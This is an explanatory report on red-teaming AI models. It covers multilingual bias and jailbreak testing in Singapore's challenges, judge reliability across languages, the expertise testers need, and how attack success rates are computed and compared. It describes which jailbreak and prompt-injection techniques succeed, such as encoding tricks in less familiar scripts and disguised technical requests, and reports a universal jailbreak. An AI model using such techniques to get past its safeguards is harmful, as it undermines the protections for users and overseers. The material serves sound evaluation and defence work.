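Before the event, the experts listed biases that mattered in their own countries. They began with nine categories, eight of which also appear in BBQ, a benchmark for bias in American English. The Indian experts added caste, which a translated version of BBQ would have missed. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young, whereas a translated BBQ would probably have tested for bias against older people.

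During the in-person event, testers flagged 829 answers in English as biased, and annotators upheld 49.2% of them. In the regional languages, testers flagged 1,380 answers, and annotators upheld 67.2%. IMDA says this suggests that safeguards against bias may be weaker in languages other than English, except Mandarin and Hindi, but warns that the testers' language skills also affected the result.

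These percentages leave out every conversation that a tester didn't flag, so they are not attack success rates. Staff connected to IMDA scored the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. Stricter scoring in English could therefore explain part of the 18-point gap. The challenge is better evidence that these biases exist, and that a single harmless-looking question often brings them out, than of the size of any language gap.

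The 2026 challenge avoided the scoring problem. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden string of text from seven simulated applications, first set up in English and also in the local language. A tester either had the string or didn't, so nobody needed to judge whether an answer was harmful. IMDA reports the share of attempts that succeeded for four types of attack:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
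|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in wording or dialect | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Altering characters or encoding | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using politeness, authority or cultural conventions | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The biggest increase was for attacks that exploit how a model splits text into tokens, the fragments it processes. IMDA suggests that less familiar scripts produce irregular fragments, which make it harder for the model to apply a rule consistently. Disguised technical tasks worked about equally well in English and the regional languages, and social and cultural attacks worked less well in the regional languages, so the models were not consistently weaker outside English. The applications ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters each, so the rates provide little evidence about frontier models.

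One tester needed 58 attempts to get the hidden string in English and one in Khmer, but IMDA's two accounts differ on what the tester asked. The June report says the tester used the same question in both languages. IMDA's earlier summary, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), gives a simple question in Khmer and a more elaborate argument in English. The June report also shows one Khmer question failing against one hidden string and succeeding against another, so luck may have played a part.

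Testers from Vietnam found a weakness in the Vietnamese applications within half an hour. Their Vietnamese prompts did not produce comparable results on applications set up in other languages, such as Malay. A developer therefore can't assume that test results from one Southeast Asian language apply to the others.

### The institutes' joint test

Government institutes have run a more standardised comparison. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom to check whether test results change with the language. The full account, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also lists participants from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

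The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five categories of harm, including resistance to jailbreaks. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) gives these figures in discussing evidence that safety training can weaken outside English (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Using the same prompts in every language makes the languages easier to compare than in Singapore's 2024 challenge, where every tester wrote different ones, but translated prompts can't reveal a harm that nobody thought of in the original language. The network's third joint exercise, which Japan AISI announced alongside the multilingual one, tested agents.

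### Judges outside English

All of these comparisons except the search for hidden strings depend on a judge that can tell harmful answers from harmless ones in each language. Developers increasingly use a model as the judge, and it may be weakest in the same languages as the model it is judging. Anyanwu and colleagues therefore used only human judges.

In better-resourced languages, the measured differences are modest. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that handle images and text, compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of people in ten languages. They agreed on 95.8% of the English answers and 91.4% of the Finnish ones, so GPT-5 disagreed with people about twice as often in Finnish. If a model's true failure rate were around 5%, judging errors of this size could create a false gap between the two languages or hide a real one. The ten languages also include Arabic, Japanese and Norwegian,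 but none as poorly resourced as Yoruba.

The unsafe rate measured in a language can depend heavily on whether answers that make no sense are included in the total. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used two automated judges, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort answers from the small model Llama 3 8B into safe, unsafe and invalid. GPT-4o found nine unsafe answers out of 314 in English, but 129 unsafe and 94 invalid answers out of 311 in Swahili. The unsafe rate in Swahili is 41% if the total includes invalid answers and 59% if it doesn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 found a similar number of unsafe answers in Swahili, 133, but only 71 invalid ones.

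Agreement between two automated judges doesn't show that a Swahili speaker would agree with either. The same study also compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 300 answers in ten languages. People judged 164 of the answers safe, and GPT-4o judged 150 safe. They must have disagreed on at least 14 answers, and possibly many more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

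Native speakers don't always agree. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha between annotators of 0.86 for English and 0.70 for Bengali, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In preliminary experiments, the paper's automated judge was more accurate when it read the original answer than an English translation.

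Cuevas and colleagues had two people check the automated judge's verdicts for each country. Agreement among the three, measured by a similar statistic, was 0.96 for the American sample and 0.65 for the Indian one. One Indian reviewer agreed with the judge perfectly and the other was much more reluctant to call an answer harmful, so the judge wasn't clearly the cause of the lower figure. The team reasonably concluded that the judge was usable, but the result also shows how much the measured rate of harmful answers can depend on which local person a developer asks.

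Some mistakes are very hard to catch without local knowledge. A Thai tester in Singapore gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it as fact. Someone who didn't know the idiom would have taken the answer for a polite language lesson. Local testers can also be too quick to see bias. One flagged a model for suggesting cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner, and IMDA thought penalising this answer might be unfair.

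### Is country of origin a good proxy for local knowledge?

OpenAI said that GPT-4o's testers had backgrounds in 29 countries, but this doesn't show what they knew about those countries. For example, a Yoruba-speaking chemist who left Lagos at age six and now lives in Toronto would add Nigeria to the list, but she may never have seen the scams that circulate there now. A German who has worked in a Lagos bank for 15 years would probably be a better tester for financial fraud, but would add only Germany.

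The emigrant may still be useful. She can tell whether a Yoruba answer makes sense, and she may know about frauds that target Nigerians abroad, but her country of origin doesn't show which of these things she can do. It would be more informative to ask where a tester has lived recently, which languages they use for everyday business, and what they know about the harm being tested. In Singapore's challenges, institutes in each country helped to find the testers, who are therefore more likely to know the country as it is now. Microsoft will also have to decide whether to select specialists by origin or by these other criteria for its planned regional network.

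Testing in a language also does not cover every country where it is spoken. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, but the Spanish tests in *Anecdoctoring* concern the United States, because *Anecdoctoring* deliberately excluded claims from elsewhere. A developer that used them could truthfully say it had tested disinformation in Spanish without testing any stories from Mexico or Peru. Malay poses the same problem on a smaller scale. When the 2024 testers discussed bias, the Malaysians raised their country's racial quotas and the Singaporeans raised the treatment of locals compared with foreigners.

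Language and culture also vary within countries. India's testers worked in Hindi and English, which leaves out hundreds of millions of people who mainly speak another language. IMDA acknowledges that a few experts may not represent a whole country. Even in the United States, a tester who writes only standard English can miss a serious problem. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models gave speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments.

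### Do severe technical risks depend on place?

A developer could reply that testing across languages and countries matters little for the most dangerous misuse. The steps for growing a pathogen are the same in every country, and a biologist can judge an answer about them without local knowledge. On this view, a limited budget is better spent on a few excellent biologists than on speakers of 45 languages.

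A safeguard has to recognise a dangerous request in whatever language it arrives. Free translation software lets attackers exploit a weakness in Yoruba, for example, without speaking it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models, warns about low-resource languages, mixed-language prompts and changes of script in guidance written specifically about weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

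However, there is still little evidence of a large gap in this area. In the Nigerian study, models refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin, and the attacks succeeded 27% of the time in both. For political manipulation, models refused 40% of requests in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. The harmful instructions concerned dangerous or illegal acts using materials common in Nigeria, so the results don't show how models would respond to an expert's questions about a weapon.

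A model's poor language skills also give some protection, since a model that understands 8% of Yoruba prompts is unlikely to produce a correct laboratory protocol in Yoruba. This protection shrinks as models improve, and the danger is greatest when a model can answer in a language but has not yet learned to refuse in it, as was apparently the case with GPT-4o mini in Yoruba.

Translated tests are a sensible choice for technical risks. Biologists can write one set of requests, and a developer can run it in every language the model works in, with far more tries per language than the seven in the earlier example. The biologists would have to read most of the answers in translation, so a bilingual reviewer should check at least a sample for translation errors that make a dangerous answer look incorrect. People with local knowledge could then spend their time on fraud, elections and stereotypes,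 where translated tests are a poor substitute for their work.

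## Expertise: who can find a failure and who can recognise one

A red team needs people who can get past a model's safeguards, people who know the subject well enough to ask for what matters, and people who can judge whether an answer is dangerous, wrong or harmless. One tester may not have all three skills. For example, a biologist who checks translated answers or a banker who recognises a Lagos loan scam may be bad at getting a model to misbehave. A team that lacks any of these skills can miss failures or report false ones.

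### What goes wrong when a skill is missing

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot would help someone make a poisonous gas. A talented jailbreaker who knows no chemistry gets a page of confident instructions and reports a serious failure. A chemist would see that the reaction doesn't work. The safeguards did fail, because the model should have refused, but the answer would not have helped anyone make the gas. The jailbreaker also gets a two-line reply about handling an ordinary industrial chemical and doesn't report it, although the reply solves the problem that would have stopped most amateurs.

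A chemist working alone would make a different mistake. She knows which step stops most amateurs and asks about it directly. The model refuses, and refuses again both times she rewords the question. She reports that the safeguards held, although the jailbreaker might have got the answer in an afternoon if he had known to ask for it.

Even when nobody disputes the facts, a grader can be wrong about whether the developer wants to prevent an answer. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test for hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. A reader who saw only the scores would have thought the new model produced more hateful content.

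SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Its staff found that the model consistently recognised high-risk requests and kept its answers short and general. But they didn't systematically test whether jailbreaks would change this, so they remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them. That attack is a good reason not to treat subject specialists' favourable verdict as a test of the safeguards, though it doesn't show that the biology safeguards were equally weak.

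### Why better models need better judges

Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is and may have to work harder to jailbreak the model.

Judging a model's output gets harder as models get stronger. A weak model's laboratory protocol may contain mistakes that any biology graduate would notice. A stronger model's protocol may contain no mistakes, or just one, in a step that only a few specialists have ever carried out. A graduate would probably find both versions of the stronger model's protocol convincing and couldn't say which one was dangerous.

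In some areas, models may already give answers that go beyond their judges' knowledge. On SecureBio's fixed tests of expert-level biology, the later version of GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts. The security firm Irregular found that the model could sometimes perform complex cyber tasks requiring niche knowledge that most expert operators lack. An expert judging such an answer can check the familiar parts but has to look up the rest or ask someone else.

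In cybersecurity, testers can often avoid relying on opinion by running the attack in a closed environment. In OpenAI's most open-ended cyber test, a crashed program counts only as a lead, and the model is credited with finding a serious weakness only if there is reproducible proof. Nobody can responsibly test a protocol for a dangerous pathogen this way, so biological risk assessments will probably depend on expert opinion for longer.

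MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's published evidence on chemical and biological risk, shows how much a risk conclusion can depend on the people who read the model's answers. Anthropic had concluded that the model couldn't replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. According to MCNAIR, most of that conclusion rests on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. If the people reading the answers underestimated them, the conclusion could be wrong even though every test went as planned.

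### How developers combine the skills

A developer can combine the expertise of jailbreakers and biologists by having them work together directly or by using a scoring rubric. With a rubric, a biologist writes down what a dangerous answer would have to contain, and jailbreakers try to get the model to produce it. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. It provided some of the prompts and rubrics, and outside experts developed other rubrics, which were then mapped to OpenAI's categories of biological risk. Sustained attacks by expert jailbreakers got dangerous answers out of the model itself, but a separate classifier caught the serious ones.

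Rubrics let a few specialists support many attackers, but they can list only the dangers those specialists thought of. An answer that solves the problem in an unexpected way might score low, so a specialist should also read a sample of the low-scoring answers.

In a 2025 trial summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic had different people write and grade plans for acquiring biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The participants came from the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Deloitte, a professional services firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

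The trial was an uplift study, and participants did not need to know how to jailbreak because the safeguards had been removed. Its practice of having different people write and judge the plans would suit red-teaming too, since people who have spent two days on a plan are poor judges of its quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 biology campaign also separated finding failures from judging them, but OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, made the final judgement.

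Panels of experts are another option. According to Section 2 of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 12 experts took part in red-teaming that rated how much the model helped, and the median rating was 2 out of 4. The summary describes the model as a "force multiplier" that saves experts meaningful time but can't consistently offer new insights.

A median can hide important disagreement. With 12 experts, the median could still be 2 even if five had given the highest rating. If those five were the only ones who had worked with the relevant pathogen, the median would be the wrong rating to rely on. Publishing every rating, with each expert's general area of expertise, would help readers see whether this had happened.

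Government testers may know things that a company can't easily find out, such as what went wrong in secret weapons programmes. For GPT-5.5, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in capability over a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals. In its summary of the test, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone used classified knowledge, how many experts took part or how they rated the answers. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, but it means the public has to trust the judges without knowing much about them.

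Developers also need experts who can recognise a harmless request. OpenAI asked the Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of advisers, where its safeguards might block legitimate security work. The advisers said many kinds of authorised research into software flaws should remain available, for example when people test their own systems and the output is limited to defensive uses. A team of only attackers would have little reason to raise this problem, since they would see every refusal as a success for the safeguards.

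### Lived experience as expertise

The STAR study treats the experience of belonging to a group as a form of expertise. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge conversations about medicine and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs. Likewise, they had women judge attacks on women, and Black people judge attacks on Black people. They also collected some ratings from people outside the targeted group for comparison.

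Raters used a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", to say whether the chatbot had broken a rule. In conversations about hate speech, raters from the targeted group said the rule was definitely or probably broken 50% of the time, compared with 41% for other raters, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

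The study's combined figures are less reliable than its separate rates for each rule. Raters outside the group found a violation in 30% of all these conversations according to the text, but 39% according to the table. Neither figure is what one would expect for the two rules together, since the rate was 41% for each rule separately.

The raters' explanations suggest possible reasons for the difference. People from the targeted group more often objected when the chatbot referred to the group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype, such as being naturally good at mathematics. Other raters appeared more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. They also seemed to give the chatbot more credit for refusals and disclaimers.

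A higher rate of violations doesn't prove that the matched raters were more accurate, because there was no independent answer to check against. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to decide whether it is offensive. Someone else might be able to define hate speech just as well, but that wouldn't settle whose judgement a developer should follow.

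In this study, at least, belonging to the targeted group helped people recognise hate speech but did not make them noticeably better at getting a model to produce it. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks and other testers carried out the rest, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they succeeded.

One objection to matching is that identity is a crude stand-in for knowledge. A man who moderates an online community may know its slurs about women better than a woman who has never come across them. The weak result for stereotypes gives this objection some support, and so does the raters' disagreement. Their Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure used earlier for Bengali, was only 0.50 across the study's policy areas. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the instructions, for example on whether a fictional story containing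 stereotypes broke the rules.

The study compared people inside and outside a group, so it doesn't show whether identity or knowledge made the difference. A better test would include moderators or researchers who study abuse of the group without belonging to it. Until someone runs one, matching seems a reasonable default for hate speech, especially with STAR's other precaution. When two raters were at least two steps apart on the scale, a third read their reasons and gave a separate rating, and STAR kept all three ratings.

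### Red-teaming by computer scientists

Many people who build public test sets work without outside experts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of harmful prompts, and none reported working on red-teaming with anyone from outside computer science. A few had done so on other projects, including one who worked with biologists on drug discovery.

The interviewees struggled with judgements that outside experts could have helped with. Two found it hard to say whether a model that supplies Ed Sheeran's lyrics has violated copyright. One of the two also removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. A third pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that pose no real risk, and the tester then has to decide whether the answer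 counts as a failure. One interviewee said that judging instructions for poison gas requires professionals.

Eight of the 22 interviewees had people check at least some of the results, but most interviewees reported no particular criteria for choosing raters. One described his raters as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. Those qualities are useful, but they wouldn't help a rater much in judging the poison gas example.

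All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers found candidates through public datasets and papers, and first invited those whose work had the most downloads, GitHub stars and citations. The sample therefore represents people who publish popular test sets, mostly at universities. It is poor evidence about the private campaigns of OpenAI or Anthropic, which do recruit biologists and security specialists. Even for academics, 22 is a small sample. By the formula used earlier for clean tries, finding no one who worked with outside experts is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, and that assumes a random sample, which this was not.

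The finding still matters to developers because test sets get reused. Ten of the interviewees built on existing test sets, and often kept the definitions of harm along with the prompts. A computer scientist's guess about copyright law can therefore end up in several later evaluations without a lawyer ever reviewing it.

### What people add to automation

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's in-house red team up to October 2024. The team's software, PyRIT, can rewrite a prompt in many forms, run known attack strategies, score the replies, and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work. People decide which risks to look for, design attacks that combine weaknesses in different parts of a product, and define new kinds of harm.

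The software can use a model as the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this works well for simple tasks, such as identifying hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related subjects. In several operations, the team had to ask specialists to assess material that neither its own staff nor a model could. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automation will leave people more time for the most valuable work. That seems realistic for easy cases, but hard cases will still need the same few specialists.

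STAR's results also cast some doubt on whether hate speech is an easy case. If ratings from people inside and outside a group differ by nine percentage points, a model whose ratings match the average may reflect the outsiders' judgement rather than the group's.

Some of Microsoft's tests required no skill at jailbreaking. In one operation, the team played users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one or talked about harming themselves. These users aren't trying to break anything, so the hard part is knowing which replies could hurt them. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines with examples of acceptable and risky replies. In another test, the team asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders. Someone had to think of this test, though software could have produced any number of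 images for it. The team generated 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand.

Attacking also takes more than one kind of knowledge, because an expert in getting chatbots past their refusals might never check for outdated software. The team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component with a known type of security flaw, which could have given an attacker access to internal systems.

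These examples come from a company describing how useful its own team was, and they don't compare the team's findings with what automation alone would have found. Automated attackers have also improved since 2024. GPT-Red, for instance, beat human contestants in OpenAI's own comparison. There is probably now a stronger case for using human testers to choose questions and judge answers than to write attacks.

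### Describing the experts in public

Developers often describe their testers' expertise as a list of self-reported fields, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. "Chemistry" on such a list could mean a toxicologist or someone who develops paint. The list also doesn't show whether that person could jailbreak a model, or whether anyone asked them to judge an answer. A PhD is easier to verify but has the same limits.

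Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose testers' backgrounds and focus areas, along with the model versions and selected findings. These disclosures would be much more useful if developers broke them down by risk area and task. For chemical risk, a developer might report that two experienced jailbreakers and three toxicologists worked together for 200 hours, and that two other toxicologists rated every answer on a four-point scale and agreed on 80% of them. Nobody could repeat an attack from that description. If the field is so small that the description might identify the testers, the developer could describe their experience in broader terms.

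Developers could also test the raters by mixing in answers with errors or dangers that specialists had already confirmed, then publishing the share that the raters caught. Raters who miss a third of these have probably missed failures in the other answers too, whatever their qualifications.

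## Attack success rates: how they are computed and when they can be compared

Developers usually reduce the verdicts to a single percentage, the attack success rate, regardless of who judges the answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the rate for prompt injection is 0%, 0.3%, 4.7%, 8% or 63%, depending on the test. None of these figures is a mistake. They differ because a success rate describes the whole test, and the model is only one part of it.

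### The parts of a success rate

To compute a rate, a team needs a set of harmful goals, a way of attacking, a system with its settings, a judge, and a rule for combining attempts. Suppose the team tries each of *N* goals *K* times, and the judge scores every attempt 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. There are two common ways to combine the scores:

Per-attempt rate = total score ÷ (*N* × *K*)

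At-least-once rate = number of goals with at least one success ÷ *N*

If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 30 of those goals, the per-attempt success rate is 3% and the at-least-once rate is 30%. Both are called the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the name misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while most published rates in jailbreak research are the share of goals achieved.

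The table shows how much the other parts can change the attack success rate for one model. The ART figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests was Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool. "Extended thinking" is a mode in which the model reasons for longer before responding.

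| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ART benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63.0% within 100 |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% within 200 |
| Computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% within 200 |
| Computer use, standard thinking | 0.7% | 28.6% within 200 |
| Computer use, standard thinking, extra safeguards | 0.3% | 14.3% within 200 |

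Turning on extended thinking roughly halves the coding rates, and adding safeguards halves the computer-use rates. The ART figures are much higher, at least partly because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. In the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, where people wrote their own attacks, only 0.5% of attempts on the same model succeeded.

Anthropic's browser test uses another denominator. An attacker gets 100 attempts in each web environment, and Anthropic divides the successes by the number of attacks the model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the planted text. This is fair to a model that browses a lot, but the rate for a model that gets lost early can be based on a small, unrepresentative set of attacks.

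### Repeated attempts

The figures 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% are ART results, but an article on the technology site VentureBeat presents them as coding results, even though it elsewhere gives 4.7% as the model's ART score. Anthropic's coding figures, shown in the table, are much lower.

If every attempt on every ART target had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the share of targets broken within *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured shares are 33.6% and 63.0%, so the formula is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred.

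The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The expected rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which almost exactly match Gray Swan's results. Three numbers aren't enough to prove this model right, or to distinguish a target that can't be broken from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts. But any spread in difficulty makes the success rate rise more slowly than it would if all targets were equally hard, because the easy targets are broken early and later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

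The attempts may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If ten attacks on the list use the same trick, a target that resists one will probably resist them all. This would flatten the curve too, but a different trick might still work, whereas a truly hard target would resist new attacks as well. An attacker who learns from each failure makes the curve steeper.

The gap is larger in coding. With standard thinking, if every attempt had the same 0.7% chance of success, the success rate within 200 attempts would be about 75%, but Anthropic reports 17.5%. So readers can't estimate the 200-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate, and developers have to measure both.

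The number of goals matters as well as the number of attempts. Anthropic doesn't give the number of goals beside the computer-use results, but every 200-attempt rate there is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests 14 goals. If so, the extra safeguards reduced the number of goals the attacker achieved from four to two. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with safeguards on, or from 12 goals to 13. The safeguards presumably didn't help the attacker, so a difference of one or two goals is probably noise.

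VentureBeat describes the 0% with extended thinking as "complete resistance", but that figure is zero out of 14. By the formula for clean runs, this result is compatible with a true share of up to 19%.

VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in coding. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts (57.1% with safeguards). The computer-use rate therefore rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 78.6% for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had written in the Opus 4.5 system card that it would develop stronger attacks because the old ones had stopped working, so the increase may reflect a less robust model, stronger attacks, or both.

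Later in 2026 Anthropic also changed the benchmark. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced ART with a new test, developed with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, because Claude models had almost saturated ART. The new test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from the July card for Claude Opus 5. Attacks on that model succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

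The 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and the 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different attacks and scenarios, so the drop doesn't measure progress between the two models. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is much better because both were run on the new test.

### When the judge is wrong

Judges miss some real successes and count some failures as successes. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate a team should expect to report is:

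(share of successes caught × *a*) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − *a*))

Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also counts 3% of failures as successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the judge counts 18 of them along with about 29 of the 980 failures. The team reports 47 successes, most of which were actually failures. Although the judge classifies about 97% of attempts correctly, the reported rate of 4.7% is more than twice the true rate.

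Halving the true rate to 1% would reduce the reported rate only to 3.9%, and a perfectly safe model would still score 3%. For a very unsafe model, the reported rate is too low. A true rate of 50% is reported as 46.5%, because missed successes outnumber false alarms.

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them:

*a* = (reported rate − share of failures miscounted) ÷ (share of successes caught − share of failures miscounted)

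This recovers the 2%. But when attacks rarely succeed, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the judge's estimated error rates. If the team believes that its judge counts 4% of failed attacks as successes instead of 3%, the corrected rate drops from 2% to 0.9%. To tell 3% from 4% reliably, the team has to check well over a thousand failed attacks by hand, and it may have to measure the error rates again for each language.

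False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. With 100 attempts per goal, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 95% of the goals if this judge's mistakes were independent. A judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar answers, so the inflation would be smaller, but evaluators still need a more accurate judge to trust a high at-least-once rate than to trust a per-attempt rate.

### When two rates can be compared

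Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, compare attack success rates with survival rates in medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% of those on the old drug do, that is a fact about the people in the trial. Anyone who calls the new drug better is also making a claim about other patients and assuming that three-year survival is the right measure. Nobody would accept the claim if the trial had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues think jailbreak researchers often make this kind of comparison.

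A reported attack success rate can be treated as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define this probability, a researcher has to specify which population of goals the test represents, what the attacker can do, and what truly counts as a success. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the intended claim. The second is measurement validity, which means that the reported rates measure those probabilities accurately.

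Their main example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. For each goal, the new method collected 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method collected only one response per goal. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so these rates don't establish which method is better.

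Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models without any jailbreak, and collected 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. The settings control how the model picks its words, and include the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. For the 13B chat model, the one-response success rate stayed at about 20% under almost all settings, but the at-least-once rate over 49 responses rose with the temperature.

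The success rate over 49 responses can rise while the one-response rate stays the same. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always answers 20 of the 100 requests and never answers the other 80. Both rates are then 20%. If at a high temperature it answers each request one time in five, the one-response rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 responses. The actual change was less extreme. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while more of the requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance. In the ART figures, the spread between easy and hard targets held down the hundred-attempt rate in the same way.

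The result does not fully carry over to the smaller 7B chat model. Its one-response rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves seem to have made some difference there.

Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and simply repeated each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a very high temperature. The model gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best method had scored 88% and many others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so Chouldechova and colleagues don't treat 83% and 88% as directly comparable, but they conclude that anyone who introduces a new jailbreak should first show that it beats plain repetition.

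That seems right, although the 83% may be too high. This part of the argument assumes a perfect judge, but at very high temperatures models produce a lot of garbled text, which automated judges sometimes misclassify as harmful. With 50 responses per goal, a judge that wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes would credit a perfectly safe model with a success on up to 39% of goals.

Some of the requests Chu and colleagues used weren't harmful. One, in a category meant to break companies' rules on adult content, asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy from the time and found that one clearly broke it if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The success rate above 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore mainly reflects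 the models answering questions they were allowed to answer, although Chu and colleagues treated it as a weakness in the models.

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In one worked example, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For the first model, it correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The reported success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second model look less safe even though the two are equally safe.

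In practice too, it seems that changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the attack success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

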